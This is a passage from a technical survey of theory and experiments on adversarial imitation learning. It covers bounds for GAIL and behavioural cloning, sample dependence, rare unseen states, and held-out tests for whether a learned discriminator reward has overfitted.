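More seriously, all these figures treat the 3,000 pairs as independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure, but steps from the same run are dependent. If each run counted as a single sample, the confidence term would be 13Δ, which exceeds the largest gap any discriminator can show, 2Δ. The pairs also don't follow the occupancy measure's weighting over time. With γ = 0.999, 37% of the weight in a task that never ends lies beyond step 1,000, where the recordings stop. Within a recording, the first step should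 count 2.7 times as much as the last.

### A rate that is too fast

Example 1 of Xu and colleagues applies Lemma 2 to ReLU networks with L layers. Each layer has a spectral norm of at most b_s, and the lengths of its neurons' incoming weight vectors add up to at most b_n. The spectral complexity is then at most

R = L^(3/2)·b_s^(L−1)·b_n.

Example 1 gives the network's contribution to the bound as proportional to R/m, apart from a logarithm, but this does not follow from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues that it relies on. That theorem contains ‖X‖·R/m, where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all m inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√m and the term becomes B·R/√m, the form given in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Example 1 appears to have dropped ‖X‖, and the published conference version has the same rate.

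A rate of 1/m would be implausible in any case, because ReLU networks can represent linear functions, and the fit of linear functions to random labels shrinks only as 1/√m. Xu and colleagues cite Theorem 3.4 of Bartlett and colleagues, but in the current version of that paper, Theorem 3.4 is a lower bound based on the same reduction to linear functions, and the upper bound on the size of the network class is Theorem 3.3.

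With 3,000 inputs of length 1, the missing factor is √3,000, or about 55. The printed formula also wrongly implies that the discriminator's complexity stops mattering once there is enough data, because a term that shrinks as R/m eventually becomes negligible beside the confidence term. In the corrected formula, both terms shrink at the same rate, so complexity matters at every sample size. Theorem 2 is unaffected because it uses the Rademacher complexity directly.

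The formula favours networks with fewer layers, but Xu and colleagues did not find that removing layers made much difference to GAIL's performance.

### Is copying actions worse over long horizons?

Theorem 2 grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), whereas the corresponding bound for behavioural cloning grows with its square. Let ε be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Xu and colleagues prove that cloning satisfies

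V_E − V_I ≤ 2√2·R_max·√ε/(1−γ)².

One factor of the horizon arises because different actions lead to different states, and the other because rewards add up over time. Adversarial training compares occupancy measures, which already account for the difference in states, so only the second factor remains.

To argue that the square is unavoidable, they use a task with a single decision. Action 1 leads permanently to a state that pays +1 per step, and action 2 to a state that pays −1. The expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.999 the learner loses about 100. Its error ε is only 0.000011, because the one decision that matters makes up a thousandth of the occupancy measure. As γ changes, the loss stays nearly proportional to ε/(1−γ)². (The theorem has √ε where the example has ε, and it allows a loss of about 9,300 here, so the example does not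 show that the theorem is tight.)

We can also measure the same learner's error by its occupancy measure. The learner spends 15% of its time in the bad state and the expert spends 10%. Each step there lowers the return by 2, so the loss is 0.05 × 2 × 1,000 = 100, which includes the horizon only once. The policy and the loss are the same as before, and only the unit of error has changed. We therefore cannot tell which method will do better by comparing a linear bound with a quadratic one, and Xu and colleagues say they do not claim GAIL is better overall.

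A fairer comparison is how many demonstrations each method needs. When the expert and the learner are deterministic and the expert's policy belongs to a finite class Π, Xu and colleagues limit the loss from cloning to

2·R_max·log(|Π|/δ)/((1−γ)²·m).

To keep the loss below a fixed amount, m must grow with the square of the horizon. The same is true for Theorem 2, because its estimation term shrinks only as 1/√m. The table compares the two bounds for rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.999, δ = 0.05 and about 10^43 candidate policies (log|Π| = 100). The last column favours adversarial training, since it includes only the confidence term and uses the smallest possible compatible coefficient.

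| Independent pairs | Limit on loss from cloning | Confidence term for adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 69,000 | 420 |
| 1 million | 206 | 23 |
| 100 million | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The worst possible loss is 2,000, so the cloning bound guarantees nothing at 3,000 pairs. By 100 million pairs, it is tighter than the GAIL bound. Xu and colleagues (2019) reported a wider contrast, in which the required sample size grows as the fourth power of the horizon for cloning and as the square for GAIL. However, their figure for GAIL omits the Rademacher term, which shrinks as m^(−1/4) and so also requires a sample size that grows as the fourth power.

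The 2020 experiments favoured GAIL more clearly than the theory does. The table gives the learner's discounted reward as a share of the expert's, averaged over three training runs on each of three simulated robots. All runs used three demonstrations.

| Robot | Cloning, horizon 10 | Cloning, 100 | Cloning, 1,000 | GAIL, horizon 10 | GAIL, 100 | GAIL, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
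| HalfCheetah | 38% | 27% | 13% | 18% | 49% | 81% |
| Hopper | 99% | 56% | 18% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Walker2d | 105% | 71% | 32% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

Unlike cloning, GAIL also trained in the simulator, for 3 million steps. When Xu and colleagues provided many demonstrations, cloning became competitive with GAIL.

### The challenge to the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning often avoids the quadratic penalty. They studied the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. They count n whole runs of H steps, which are independent even though the steps within them are not. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

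V_E − V_I ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals H and the bound is linear in the horizon. The linear bound requires log|Π| not to grow with H, a reasonable assumption when one network chooses the action at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the bound is again quadratic in H.

The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. The two make the same choices until the first departure, so this probability is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's. A run with a departure loses at most R, however many further mistakes follow.

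The cloning bound of Xu and colleagues gives nearly the same result when expressed in terms of runs. With n runs of H independent pairs each, m is nH, and one factor of the horizon cancels. Foster and colleagues prove that the result still holds when the steps are dependent, but note that it can fail for other losses, such as the fraction of wrong actions.

If the expert acts randomly, they find that keeping the loss below a fixed amount can require a number of runs proportional to H². Their lower bound holds for any imitation method, even one that practises in the environment and queries the expert, so GAIL can do no better in the worst case. However, they compare cloning with methods that query the expert, not with GAIL, and they cite work showing better horizon dependence for learners that know the environment or can practise in it. Their main results also assume that the policy class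 contains the expert, which is doubtful for a human demonstrator who reacts to things the robot's sensors miss.

In their own experiments on Walker2d and an Atari game, the share of the possible reward lost by cloning stayed level or fell slightly as the runs got longer. This seems to contradict the Walker2d row above, perhaps partly because longer runs supply more training pairs, whereas Xu and colleagues used 3,000 pairs at every horizon.

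None of these bounds gives a useful guarantee for three demonstrations. With log|Π| = 100, the bound of Foster and colleagues allows a loss 276 times the largest possible reward.

### A bound for the discriminator alone

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) addresses the narrower question of how good the discriminator is when the policy is fixed. The paper's variant of GAIL learns from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, some of which are scored for how likely they are to be optimal. Its discriminator D is high for the learner, but replacing D with 1 − D does not change the result.

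The bounds compare the discriminator that does best on the samples with the one in the same class that would do best on the full distributions. The training objective differs between the two by at most a sum of Rademacher and confidence terms, one of each for the unscored demonstrations, the scored demonstrations and the learner's own data. More data from the learner shrinks only the learner's terms. If the discriminator's output D stays between 0.01 and 0.99 and δ is 0.05, 3,000 unscored pairs alone contribute a confidence term of 0.52. That is large for an objective that is −1.39 when the discriminator always outputs ½ and cannot exceed 0.

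Even if this bound were tight, it would not guarantee that each individual score is accurate. The objective averages over the demonstrations and the learner's data, so D can be badly wrong on inputs that rarely appear in either.

### Why a good policy does not make the reward reusable

Theorem 2 bounds how much of the true reward the learned policy loses. It gives no guarantee about the particular discriminator used to train the policy, which can be useless as a reward even when the policy is excellent.

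In the task with one decision, suppose the learner comes to match the expert exactly, choosing action 1 with probability 0.9, so that it earns the same return as the expert. An ideal discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and GAIL's reward is 0.69 per step in both the good state and the bad one. Training a new policy on this reward would not favour +1 over −1.

Stopping slightly later can be worse. Suppose the learner chooses action 1 with probability 0.95 and so outperforms the expert. The expert then visits the bad state twice as often as the learner, and the ideal discriminator's output changes as follows.

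| State | Expert's time there | Learner's time there | D | GAIL's reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 90% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 | +1 |
| Bad | 10% | 5% | 0.67 | 1.10 | −1 |

During adversarial training, these scores only nudge the learner back towards 90%, and the next update changes them. But if the engineer saves this discriminator and trains a new policy on it to convergence, that policy will always choose action 2, the worst possible behaviour. The discriminator has not overfitted, since it is ideal for the full distributions, but its scores reflect how the expert differs from one particular learner.

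The compatible coefficient doesn't rule this out. Theorem 2 requires some weighted sum of discriminators to equal the true reward, but it doesn't require training to find that sum.

Changing the environment also removes the guarantee for the policy. Both occupancy measures in Theorem 2 are defined for the environment where the expert made the recordings. If the engineer moves the cart to a wider corridor or a more slippery floor, both measures change, and the bound no longer applies to the loss. The cart may also reach states that neither the expert nor any earlier policy visited. In those states, the formula for the ideal discriminator gives 0/0, and the reward is whatever the network happens to output.

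## How much can a discriminator learn from a handful of demonstrations?

The bounds so far assume that recorded state-action pairs are drawn independently, but neighbouring steps in a run depend on each other. Twenty runs of 1,000 steps therefore provide less information than 20,000 independent pairs, though they can provide more than 20 such pairs would.

### What counts as one sample

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the expert's average offset from the centre line, and offsets k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. The average over a long run of T steps is then about as accurate as an average of T(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent readings. With ρ = 0.99, the exact formula for 1,000 steps gives 5.6 independent readings per run, or 112 for 20 runs.

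Recording each run more often adds almost no information about the average offset. Chirra and colleagues kept only every twentieth step, which reduces each run from 1,000 pairs to 50. In this example, that lowers the effective number of independent readings per run only from 5.58 to 5.56. Their standard set of 500 pairs from ten runs and the full set of 10,000 pairs would both give only about as much information about the average offset as 56 independent readings.

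The effective number of observations also depends on what the engineer wants to measure. An expert who picks a side at the start and keeps to it gives one observation of that choice per run, however long the run is. Small steering corrections in the same run may be nearly independent, so that run may give hundreds of observations of them.

### A guarantee for correlated steps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a generalisation bound that allows for this dependence. They measure how far apart two policies are by the R-distance:

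d_R(π,π′) = sup over r in R of (E_π[r] − E_π′[r]).

R is an even class of bounded reward functions that serves as the discriminator class, and E_π[r] is the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. The R-distance is therefore an integral probability metric between the two policies' long-run distributions of state-action pairs. If R consists of neural networks, the R-distance is a neural distance.

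The theorem makes two assumptions about the expert's runs. Stationarity means that every step has the same distribution, as if recording began when the expert was already in a settled routine. Exponential β-mixing means that distant steps are nearly independent. The coefficient β(k) measures how much knowing the run so far can change the probabilities of events at least k steps later, and the assumption is that

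β(k) ≤ β₀·exp(−β₁·k^α)

for some positive constants β₀, β₁ and α. A robot that walks indefinitely may satisfy both assumptions. The cart in the corridor is not stationary, because it always starts at one end, and an expert who keeps to one side for the whole run never mixes.

Take n runs of T steps and rewards between −B and B, and suppose training comes within ε of the smallest possible distance from the recordings. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's excess distance from the expert is at most a constant times

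B·√((log N + log(1/δ))·ζ/(nT)),

plus ε. Here N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to have one close to every function in R. The factor ζ is (log(β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α), which is larger when mixing is slower. The bound has the same form as one for independent samples, with nT/ζ as the number of samples. Apart from a logarithm, doubling the length of each run therefore helps as much as doubling the number of runs. For networks with D layers of width d and spectral norms of at most 1, log N is roughly d²D times a logarithm, so the bound depends on the number of weights, like that of Arora and colleagues.

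The proof cuts a recording into 2m blocks of b steps and takes every other block. The chosen blocks are b steps apart, so they are almost independent if b is large. A lemma shows that replacing them with independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most (m−1)·β(b). The average reward over a block counts as one sample, and McDiarmid's inequality and the Rademacher complexity apply to the m blocks as they did to independent pairs. The same argument covers the blocks left out. If the average over the whole recording is far from its true value, the average over at least one of the two sets of blocks must be too, so the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two sets' failure probabilities. When α is 1, b needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of the recording, because β(b) shrinks exponentially.

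When there are several runs, Chen and colleagues join them end to end and cut up the combined sequence. We can apply their formula for b to the 20 runs of 1,000 steps, assuming that β(k) = ρ^k and δ = 0.05.

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Independent readings of the average offset | Blocks in the theorem (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1,060 | 74 |
| 0.99 | 112 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 27 | Fewer than 1 |

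The theorem's count is much lower because it must hold for every function in R and every kind of dependence that the mixing assumption permits. In the middle row, each block is about 1,420 steps, longer than a run. An engineer who knows that the runs are independent can do better by treating each run as one block, which gives 20 samples without any assumption about mixing.

None of these counts is enough for a useful guarantee. With 74 blocks, the confidence term in the proof is 2.2B, which exceeds the R-distance's maximum possible value of 2B. The paper's experiments don't test the bound on small samples, since they used 500 expert runs per task.

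### States that the recordings miss

A small set of recordings lacks some information that no analysis can recover. The missing mass is the total probability, under the expert's distribution, of everything that never occurs in the sample. If a state has probability p in each of N independent runs, it is absent from all of them with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds p(1−p)^N to the expected missing mass.

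Suppose that the corridor is in one of five conditions during each run, and the engineer records ten runs.

| Condition | Probability | Chance that ten runs miss it | Contribution to missing mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| One box | 30% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Person walking | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Open door | 7% | 48% | 3.4% |
| Wet floor | 3% | 74% | 2.2% |

The contributions add up to 10%, so on average one future run in ten will have a condition that is missing from the recordings. With three recordings the figure is 32%, and with 100 it is 0.15%. Longer runs would not lower these figures, because the condition stays the same throughout a run.

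In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that the expected missing mass at any one step is at most 4|S|/(9N), where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrations. The bound is 22% here.

If no recording shows a wet floor, a discriminator can only score driving on a wet floor by how closely it resembles driving on a dry one. This works if the expert drives the same way on both, but if the expert slows down on wet floors, no discriminator class can learn that from these recordings.

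Rajaraman and colleagues turned this observation into lower bounds that hold for every imitation method. They consider runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and a policy that can differ from step to step. Any learner that has only the recordings will, on some task, have an expected loss of at least a constant times |S|H²/N, up to the maximum of H.

Their hard task has many rare states, each with probability 1/(N+1), and one common state. In every state, the expert's action earns a reward and draws the next state afresh, while any other action leads permanently to a bad state that pays nothing. At each step, the chance of meeting a state that the recordings miss is of order |S|/N. Over H steps the learner therefore goes wrong with probability of order |S|H/N, and each mistake costs the rest of the run. Behavioural cloning matches this bound when the expert is deterministic,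 so no method that only has the recordings can do better in the worst case. (This agrees with the cloning bound of Foster and colleagues for separate policies.)

Letting the learner ask the expert what to do during N practice runs does not improve the worst case. If the learner follows the expert's advice, it collects the same data as N recordings would give, and if it departs from it, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that run.

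Adversarial imitation also uses a simulator, so the relevant limit is the lower one, of order |S|H/N, for a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. The hard task behind this limit is like a building with separate rooms. The cart starts in one room, cannot leave it, and earns a reward only for taking the expert's action there. Suppose there are six rooms and ten recordings, and the cart starts in each of five rooms with probability 1/11 and in the sixth with probability 6/11. On average, 17.5% of new runs then start in a room that the recordings miss. If there are two actions and nothing indicates which one the expert prefers in those rooms, the learner loses an average of about 88 out of a possible reward of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Unlimited practice in the simulator doesn't reduce this loss, because every action leaves the cart in the same room.

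Rajaraman and colleagues also designed MIMIC-MD, a method for known environments whose loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. It splits the recordings in half and copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state during runs that reach states missing from the first half, and matches those frequencies. They conjecture that ordinary distribution matching cannot achieve this rate, because it may choose a different action from the expert's even in states where the recordings show what the expert did.

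### Why one run can be enough

In practice, adversarial imitation often succeeds with far less data than it would need in these worst cases. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained learners on a single recording of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversarial method, TV-AIL, minimises the total variation distance between the learner's state-action pairs and the recorded ones. The table shows the expert's total reward minus the learner's, averaged over five trials, so negative numbers mean the learner did better.

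| Steps per run | Loss from cloning | Loss from TV-AIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

To explain this, Xu and colleagues study tasks with a finite number of states, some good and some bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state, which the learner can never leave. This is a simplified model of a robot that falls over and ends its run. They prove that for such tasks, if the learner knows how the environment works, the expected loss from TV-AIL is at most of order

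min(1, √(|S|/N)),

however long the runs are.

A small example shows how the learner can discover an action it has never seen. There are two good states, A and B, two actions, and two steps. Runs start in A or B with equal probability. Both recordings happen to start in A, and at the second step one is in A and the other in B. A cloning learner has to guess what to do if it starts in B, so it goes wrong in a quarter of runs and loses 0.5 of a possible 2 on average.

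Let q be the probability that TV-AIL's policy chooses the wrong action when it starts in B. At the first step, the mismatch with the recordings does not depend on q, because neither action in B appears in them. Suppose the expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability. At the second step, the recordings are then split equally between A and B, while mistakes have moved q/2 of the learner's probability into the bad state, taking q/4 each from A and B. The mismatch at this step is therefore q, and the policy that minimises it has q = 0. The same reasoning works for every step except the last, which has no later step to correct it, so the loss can be as large as 1 but does not grow with the horizon.

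Because TV-AIL uses total variation, the discriminator in this example can memorise the recordings, and it gives both actions in B the same low score at the first step. The policy still learns the right action, because only that action leads to states with high scores. An overfitted discriminator can therefore train a good policy when mistakes lead to states the expert never visits.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the effect in a task with 20 states, two actions and 1,000 steps. With one recording, cloning lost 998.9 of a possible 1,000 and TV-AIL lost 0.71. They conclude that neural networks are not the main reason for success with few recordings. However, the argument requires the learner to return to exactly the recorded states, which is possible only when there are finitely many states. In a continuous space, an unrestricted discriminator would give all the learner's behaviour the same low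 score, including the later steps that guided the learner in this task. On a real robot, the discriminator still has to generalise from recorded states to nearby ones.

The result also depends on how the states are connected. Xu and colleagues show that in tasks like the building with separate rooms, where an early mistake has no later consequence that would reveal it, TV-AIL's loss can be of order H·√(|S|/N), capped at H.

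### When the learner must explore

A robot usually has to learn by practising how its environment responds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced OPT-AIL, a method for this case, in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024). They bounded the number of demonstrations separately from the number of practice runs.

OPT-AIL learns a reward function, which serves as the discriminator, and a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward after each action. In each round, it chooses the reward using an algorithm that performs nearly as well over all rounds as the best single reward in hindsight. It fits the Q-function to the practice data so far, with a bonus for predicting high total reward from the start of a run, which encourages the policy to explore. The final policy is picked at random from the policies produced in all the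 rounds.

The proof splits the learner's loss into two parts. The first comes from the difference between the learned rewards and the true reward, and depends on the demonstrations. The second comes from the policy not yet being optimal for the learned rewards, and shrinks with more practice. In the table, ε is the permitted loss (at most 1 in the OPT-AIL theorem), N_R and N_Q are the covering numbers of the reward and Q-function classes, and d measures how hard the environment is to explore with the given functions. All entries omit constants and some logarithms. MB-TAIL is an earlier adversarial method for tasks with |S| states and |A| actions.

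| Method | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning, worst case | H³·log\|Π\|/ε² | 0 |
| MB-TAIL | H^(3/2)·\|S\|/ε | H³·\|S\|²·\|A\|/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | H²·log N_R/ε² | H⁴·d·log(N_Q·N_R)/ε² |

OPT-AIL needs more interaction with the environment when either its Q-function class or its discriminator class is richer, but only a richer discriminator class also requires more demonstrations. An engineer with a fast simulator and three demonstrations therefore has more reason to limit the discriminator than the Q-function.

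The reward step also uses data from all previous policies, a case that the corollary of Arora and colleagues does not cover. Xu and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why earlier methods that reused old experience worked well.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The reward class must contain the true reward, whereas the value bound for GAIL only needed a weighted sum of discriminators to equal it. The Q-function class must contain the best Q-function for every reward in the reward class. It must also be closed under the Bellman update, which computes the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. Any errors in solving the two optimisation problems add to the bound on the loss.

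For runs of 1,000 steps and ε = 1, the factor H²/ε² alone is a million demonstrations, and H⁴/ε² is a trillion practice runs. The advantage over cloning is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the expert is deterministic and the same network chooses the action at every step, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning requires about 830,000 demonstrations when log|Π| is 100. With log N_R also equal to 100, OPT-AIL's formula gives about 100 million, times an unstated constant.

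Xu and colleagues replaced the exact optimisation with gradient steps on neural networks and added a gradient penalty to the reward. They tested this practical version of OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark, with between one and ten demonstrations and 500,000 steps of practice. It matched or exceeded the other methods on all eight tasks. With one demonstration, it was the only method to come close to the expert on tasks such as making a walker run. These results show that the practical version works, but the bounds are too loose to explain why one demonstration was enough.

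### Learning from 20 transitions

In *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) went further by subsampling each demonstration. Their main experiments used one, four or 11 runs of 1,000 steps and kept every twentieth step, which left 50, 200 or 550 transitions. On Humanoid, which has 376 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions, they used as few as 20 transitions.

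Their reward comes from two networks. The prior network has fixed random weights. The predictor learns to match the prior network's output on expert data and to differ from it on the learner's data. The mismatch h is therefore low for the expert, which is the reverse of the convention here. But the reward is exp(−h), so it is high for the expert, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

Training widens the gap between the average of h on the learner's data and its average on the expert's. Blondé and colleagues equate the largest such gap with the earth mover's distance when h is 1-Lipschitz. But their method searches only the functions the two networks can produce, so it maximises a neural distance, as in a Wasserstein GAN. They also keep the slope only approximately at 1, by fixing each layer's spectral norm.

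Over four training runs per setting, the method reached expert performance on all five simulated robot tasks and did better overall than the alternatives. On Humanoid, the only other adversarial method to make progress was based on a diffusion model. Cloning also did very well on Humanoid when given all 11,000 pairs from 11 complete runs, so the new method's advantage there is specific to scarce data. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the authors switched to a different loss for Humanoid after their usual ones failed, although they say they did not tune any method for individual tasks.

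The paper includes a concentration guarantee for the measured gap. Let n be the number of independent samples from each side, and let Δ_X be the largest distance between any two inputs. For a fixed 1-Lipschitz function h, the probability that the measured gap is off by at least ε is at most

2·exp(−ε²n/Δ_X²).

The published formula omits the factor of 2, which is needed because the error can go in either direction. With 95% probability, the gap is accurate to within 0.27·Δ_X with 50 samples and 0.43·Δ_X with 20. The gap can never exceed Δ_X, so the margin of error is wide even in this favourable case.

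The guarantee also covers only an h fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to the function that training produces. A bound for all 1-Lipschitz functions of 393 inputs would be too large to be useful unless the data vary in only a few directions. Compressing the observations can reduce the number of inputs. Also, 50 transitions from one run are not independent. If they are worth 5.6 independent samples, as in the example of the average offset, the formula gives an error of about 0.8·Δ_X.

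The small-sample theorem of Xu and colleagues may explain part of the success, since a Humanoid run ends when the robot falls. But Noise-Guided Transport also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where a run continues however badly the robot moves. The DMControl tasks that OPT-AIL learned from one demonstration also run for a fixed time, and a walker that falls can get up again.

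## How can one tell that a learned imitation reward has overfitted?

The bounds are too loose to show whether a particular discriminator has memorised its demonstrations. An engineer can test this directly by keeping some expert demonstrations out of training and checking how the discriminator scores them.

### The held-out expert test

Let T be the expert pairs that the discriminator D trained on, and H a set of expert pairs that played no part in training. The test measures

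gap = (average of D over T) − (average of D over H).

Training never used H, so D's average over H is an unbiased estimate of its true average over the expert's behaviour. The gap therefore estimates how far the training score overstates that true average. Because D does not depend on H, 185 independent samples are again enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, however large the network is.

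The theorems on sample size bound the largest error of any discriminator in the class. Apart from sampling error, one discriminator's measured gap cannot exceed this worst case, so a large gap proves that the worst case is at least as large. The block-lifting discriminator of Żołna and colleagues had a gap of about 0.5 or more, so no valid theorem could have given a much smaller bound for that class and sample.

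A small gap is weaker evidence, because it concerns only the current discriminator, and a later one may overfit more. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain why overfitting tends to set in late. At first the learner behaves so badly that its behaviour is easy to tell from the expert's. As it improves, the discriminator can keep separating the two only by using features unrelated to the task. The engineer should therefore repeat the test throughout training, which takes little compute because it only requires scoring the held-out pairs again. By the union bound, using the same 185 samples for 1,000 rounds widens the margin of error from 0.10 to 0.17, provided that nobody uses the results to adjust the training.

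The held-out set H should consist of whole runs. If the engineer sets aside random steps instead, almost every held-out step has a near-identical neighbour in the training set, and a discriminator that has memorised the recorded paths will score it highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this by withholding all the episodes from eight of its 40 maps. One of its models also needs validation data to decide when to stop training, and uses a random 20% of the remaining steps, so the withheld maps affect neither the fit nor the stopping point.

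The gap means little without the discriminator's scores on the policy's own data. The numbers in this table are invented to show typical patterns.

| Discriminator | Training expert | Held-out expert | Policy | Gap | Held-out minus policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, facing a weak policy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Memorises the recordings | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
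| Cannot separate anything | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Relies on the headlamp | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The sound discriminator and the memorising one differ little in their scores on the training expert and on the policy, so only the held-out column distinguishes them. The discriminator that cannot separate anything has almost no gap, but its reward is useless for training. One cannot tell from its scores whether the policy has matched the expert or the discriminator has failed to learn.

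The headlamp discriminator scores best in the table because the lamp is also on in the expert's new runs. A similar problem can arise with text. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models with a discriminator that distinguishes human writing from the model's. They warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on length, word choice or formatting. New human texts would share those features, so a held-out test would not reveal the problem.

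The test should average whatever quantity the policy receives as its reward, because the discriminator's output D can barely change while the reward falls sharply. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, D was 1.00 on recorded expert pairs and 0.98 on new ones, while GAIL's reward fell from 36 to 4.

### Catcher and Enduro

In 2018, Tucker and colleagues ran a held-out test on two video games. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. Enduro is an Atari racing game with traffic, bends and changing scenery. The learner received eight runs from an expert policy trained on the game's true score.

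Researchers tested a discriminator on frames from new runs by the expert it was trained on, and counted how often it classified them as the policy's. They call this the false positive rate, and regard 50% as ideal and anything higher as a sign of overfitting.

The experiments varied the number of frames in each discriminator update from 1,024 to about 16,000. (The paper prints 16,834, probably a slip for 16,384, which is 16 times 1,024.) They also varied the discriminator's input, which was either the raw image or a short encoding of it.

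The encoding came from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short vector and the other reconstructs the image from it. Standard autoencoders often lost the ball or the paddle, which take up few pixels. Tucker and colleagues' version relies on the small number of distinct colours in simple games. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for each of several classes, and each class has its own learned grey level and spread. Training maximises the probability of the actual pixels under this mixture. On frames from Pong, this version drew the moving ball much more sharply than a conventional autoencoder, although the two had similar mean squared errors.

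They trained the autoencoder on frames from random play, so it needed no demonstrations. But random play rarely gets far into a game, and they note that it probably misses many important states. The policy still received the full image of 28,224 numbers, because it had plenty of its own data.

Larger updates sharply reduced the error rate on unseen expert frames in both games. On Catcher, the encoding also reduced it when updates were small, but made little difference when they were large. On Enduro, the encoding reduced the error rate so much that it was lower with 1,024 encoded frames than with 16,000 raw ones.

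The size of the updates affected the policies' performance more than the encoding did, even on Enduro, where the encoding had done more to reduce the measured overfitting. On Catcher, the best policies came close to the expert, and the encoding did not help. On Enduro, policies trained on raw images with small updates scored zero, the same as random play. With large updates, policies scored some points with either kind of input, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more. The policies had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

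Tucker and colleagues suggest that larger datasets have other benefits that the test does not capture. One may be that the reward changes less often. To collect more frames, they ran several policy updates for each discriminator update and pooled the results. With 16 times as many frames, the reward stays fixed for 16 policy updates instead of changing after every one, which could help the policy whether or not the discriminator overfits. They left it to later work to vary the number of frames and the ratio of policy updates to discriminator updates separately.

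The 50% standard is also right only when the policy matches the expert. On Enduro, the policies were so far from the expert that a good discriminator should have recognised nearly every unseen expert frame, so even a 50% error rate would have been a bad sign. Even when a policy matches the expert, a discriminator that outputs 0.49 everywhere misclassifies every expert frame without having memorised any. In both cases, comparing the error rates on training and unseen frames would show whether the discriminator had overfitted.

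### Four runs for training and 36 for testing

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, used more held-out data. Their discriminator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to a sample. Its score is D = exp(−error), so a state-action pair scores highly if the network predicts the noise in it well. For each of four simulated robots, they had 40 runs of 1,000 steps. They trained on four runs and scored all 36,000 pairs in the other 36, counting a pair as recognised if D was at least 0.5. The table gives averages over five repeats of the training.

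| Robot | Recognised by GAIL | Recognised by DiffAIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| Walker2d | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Ant | 81.7% | 98.8% |

Wang and colleagues have doubts about the threshold. In theory the discriminator should end up outputting 0.5 everywhere, but in practice training stops earlier, often with an overfitted discriminator, so they adopted the rule. They also point out that all 40 runs of a robot came from the same trained policy, so a held-out run may closely resemble the training runs. They think this explains why GAIL did fairly well.

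The threshold removes much of the information in the discriminator's outputs. A discriminator that outputs 0.6 for every input, including the policy's, would recognise 100% of the held-out pairs. So would one that outputs 0.99 on training pairs and 0.55 on new ones, although GAIL's reward would be 4.6 on the training pairs and 0.8 on the new ones.

A poor policy can even lead to a high recognition rate, since a discriminator can easily accept expert data when the policy's data looks nothing like it. GAIL had its highest rate on Walker2d, where its policy also did worst in a separate experiment, earning 29% of the expert's reward compared with at least 86% on the other robots. That experiment used one demonstration instead of four, so the comparison is only suggestive.

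Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the total imitation reward tracked the total true reward. DiffAIL's correlations on the four tasks were between 0.97 and 1.00. GAIL's were 0.97, 0.54, −0.89 and 0.92, so on one task its reward tended to fall as the true reward rose. Yet GAIL's discriminator recognised more than 80% of unseen expert pairs on every task. The two measures can disagree because the recognition rate is computed on expert data and the correlation on the policy's data, where the reward is actually used.

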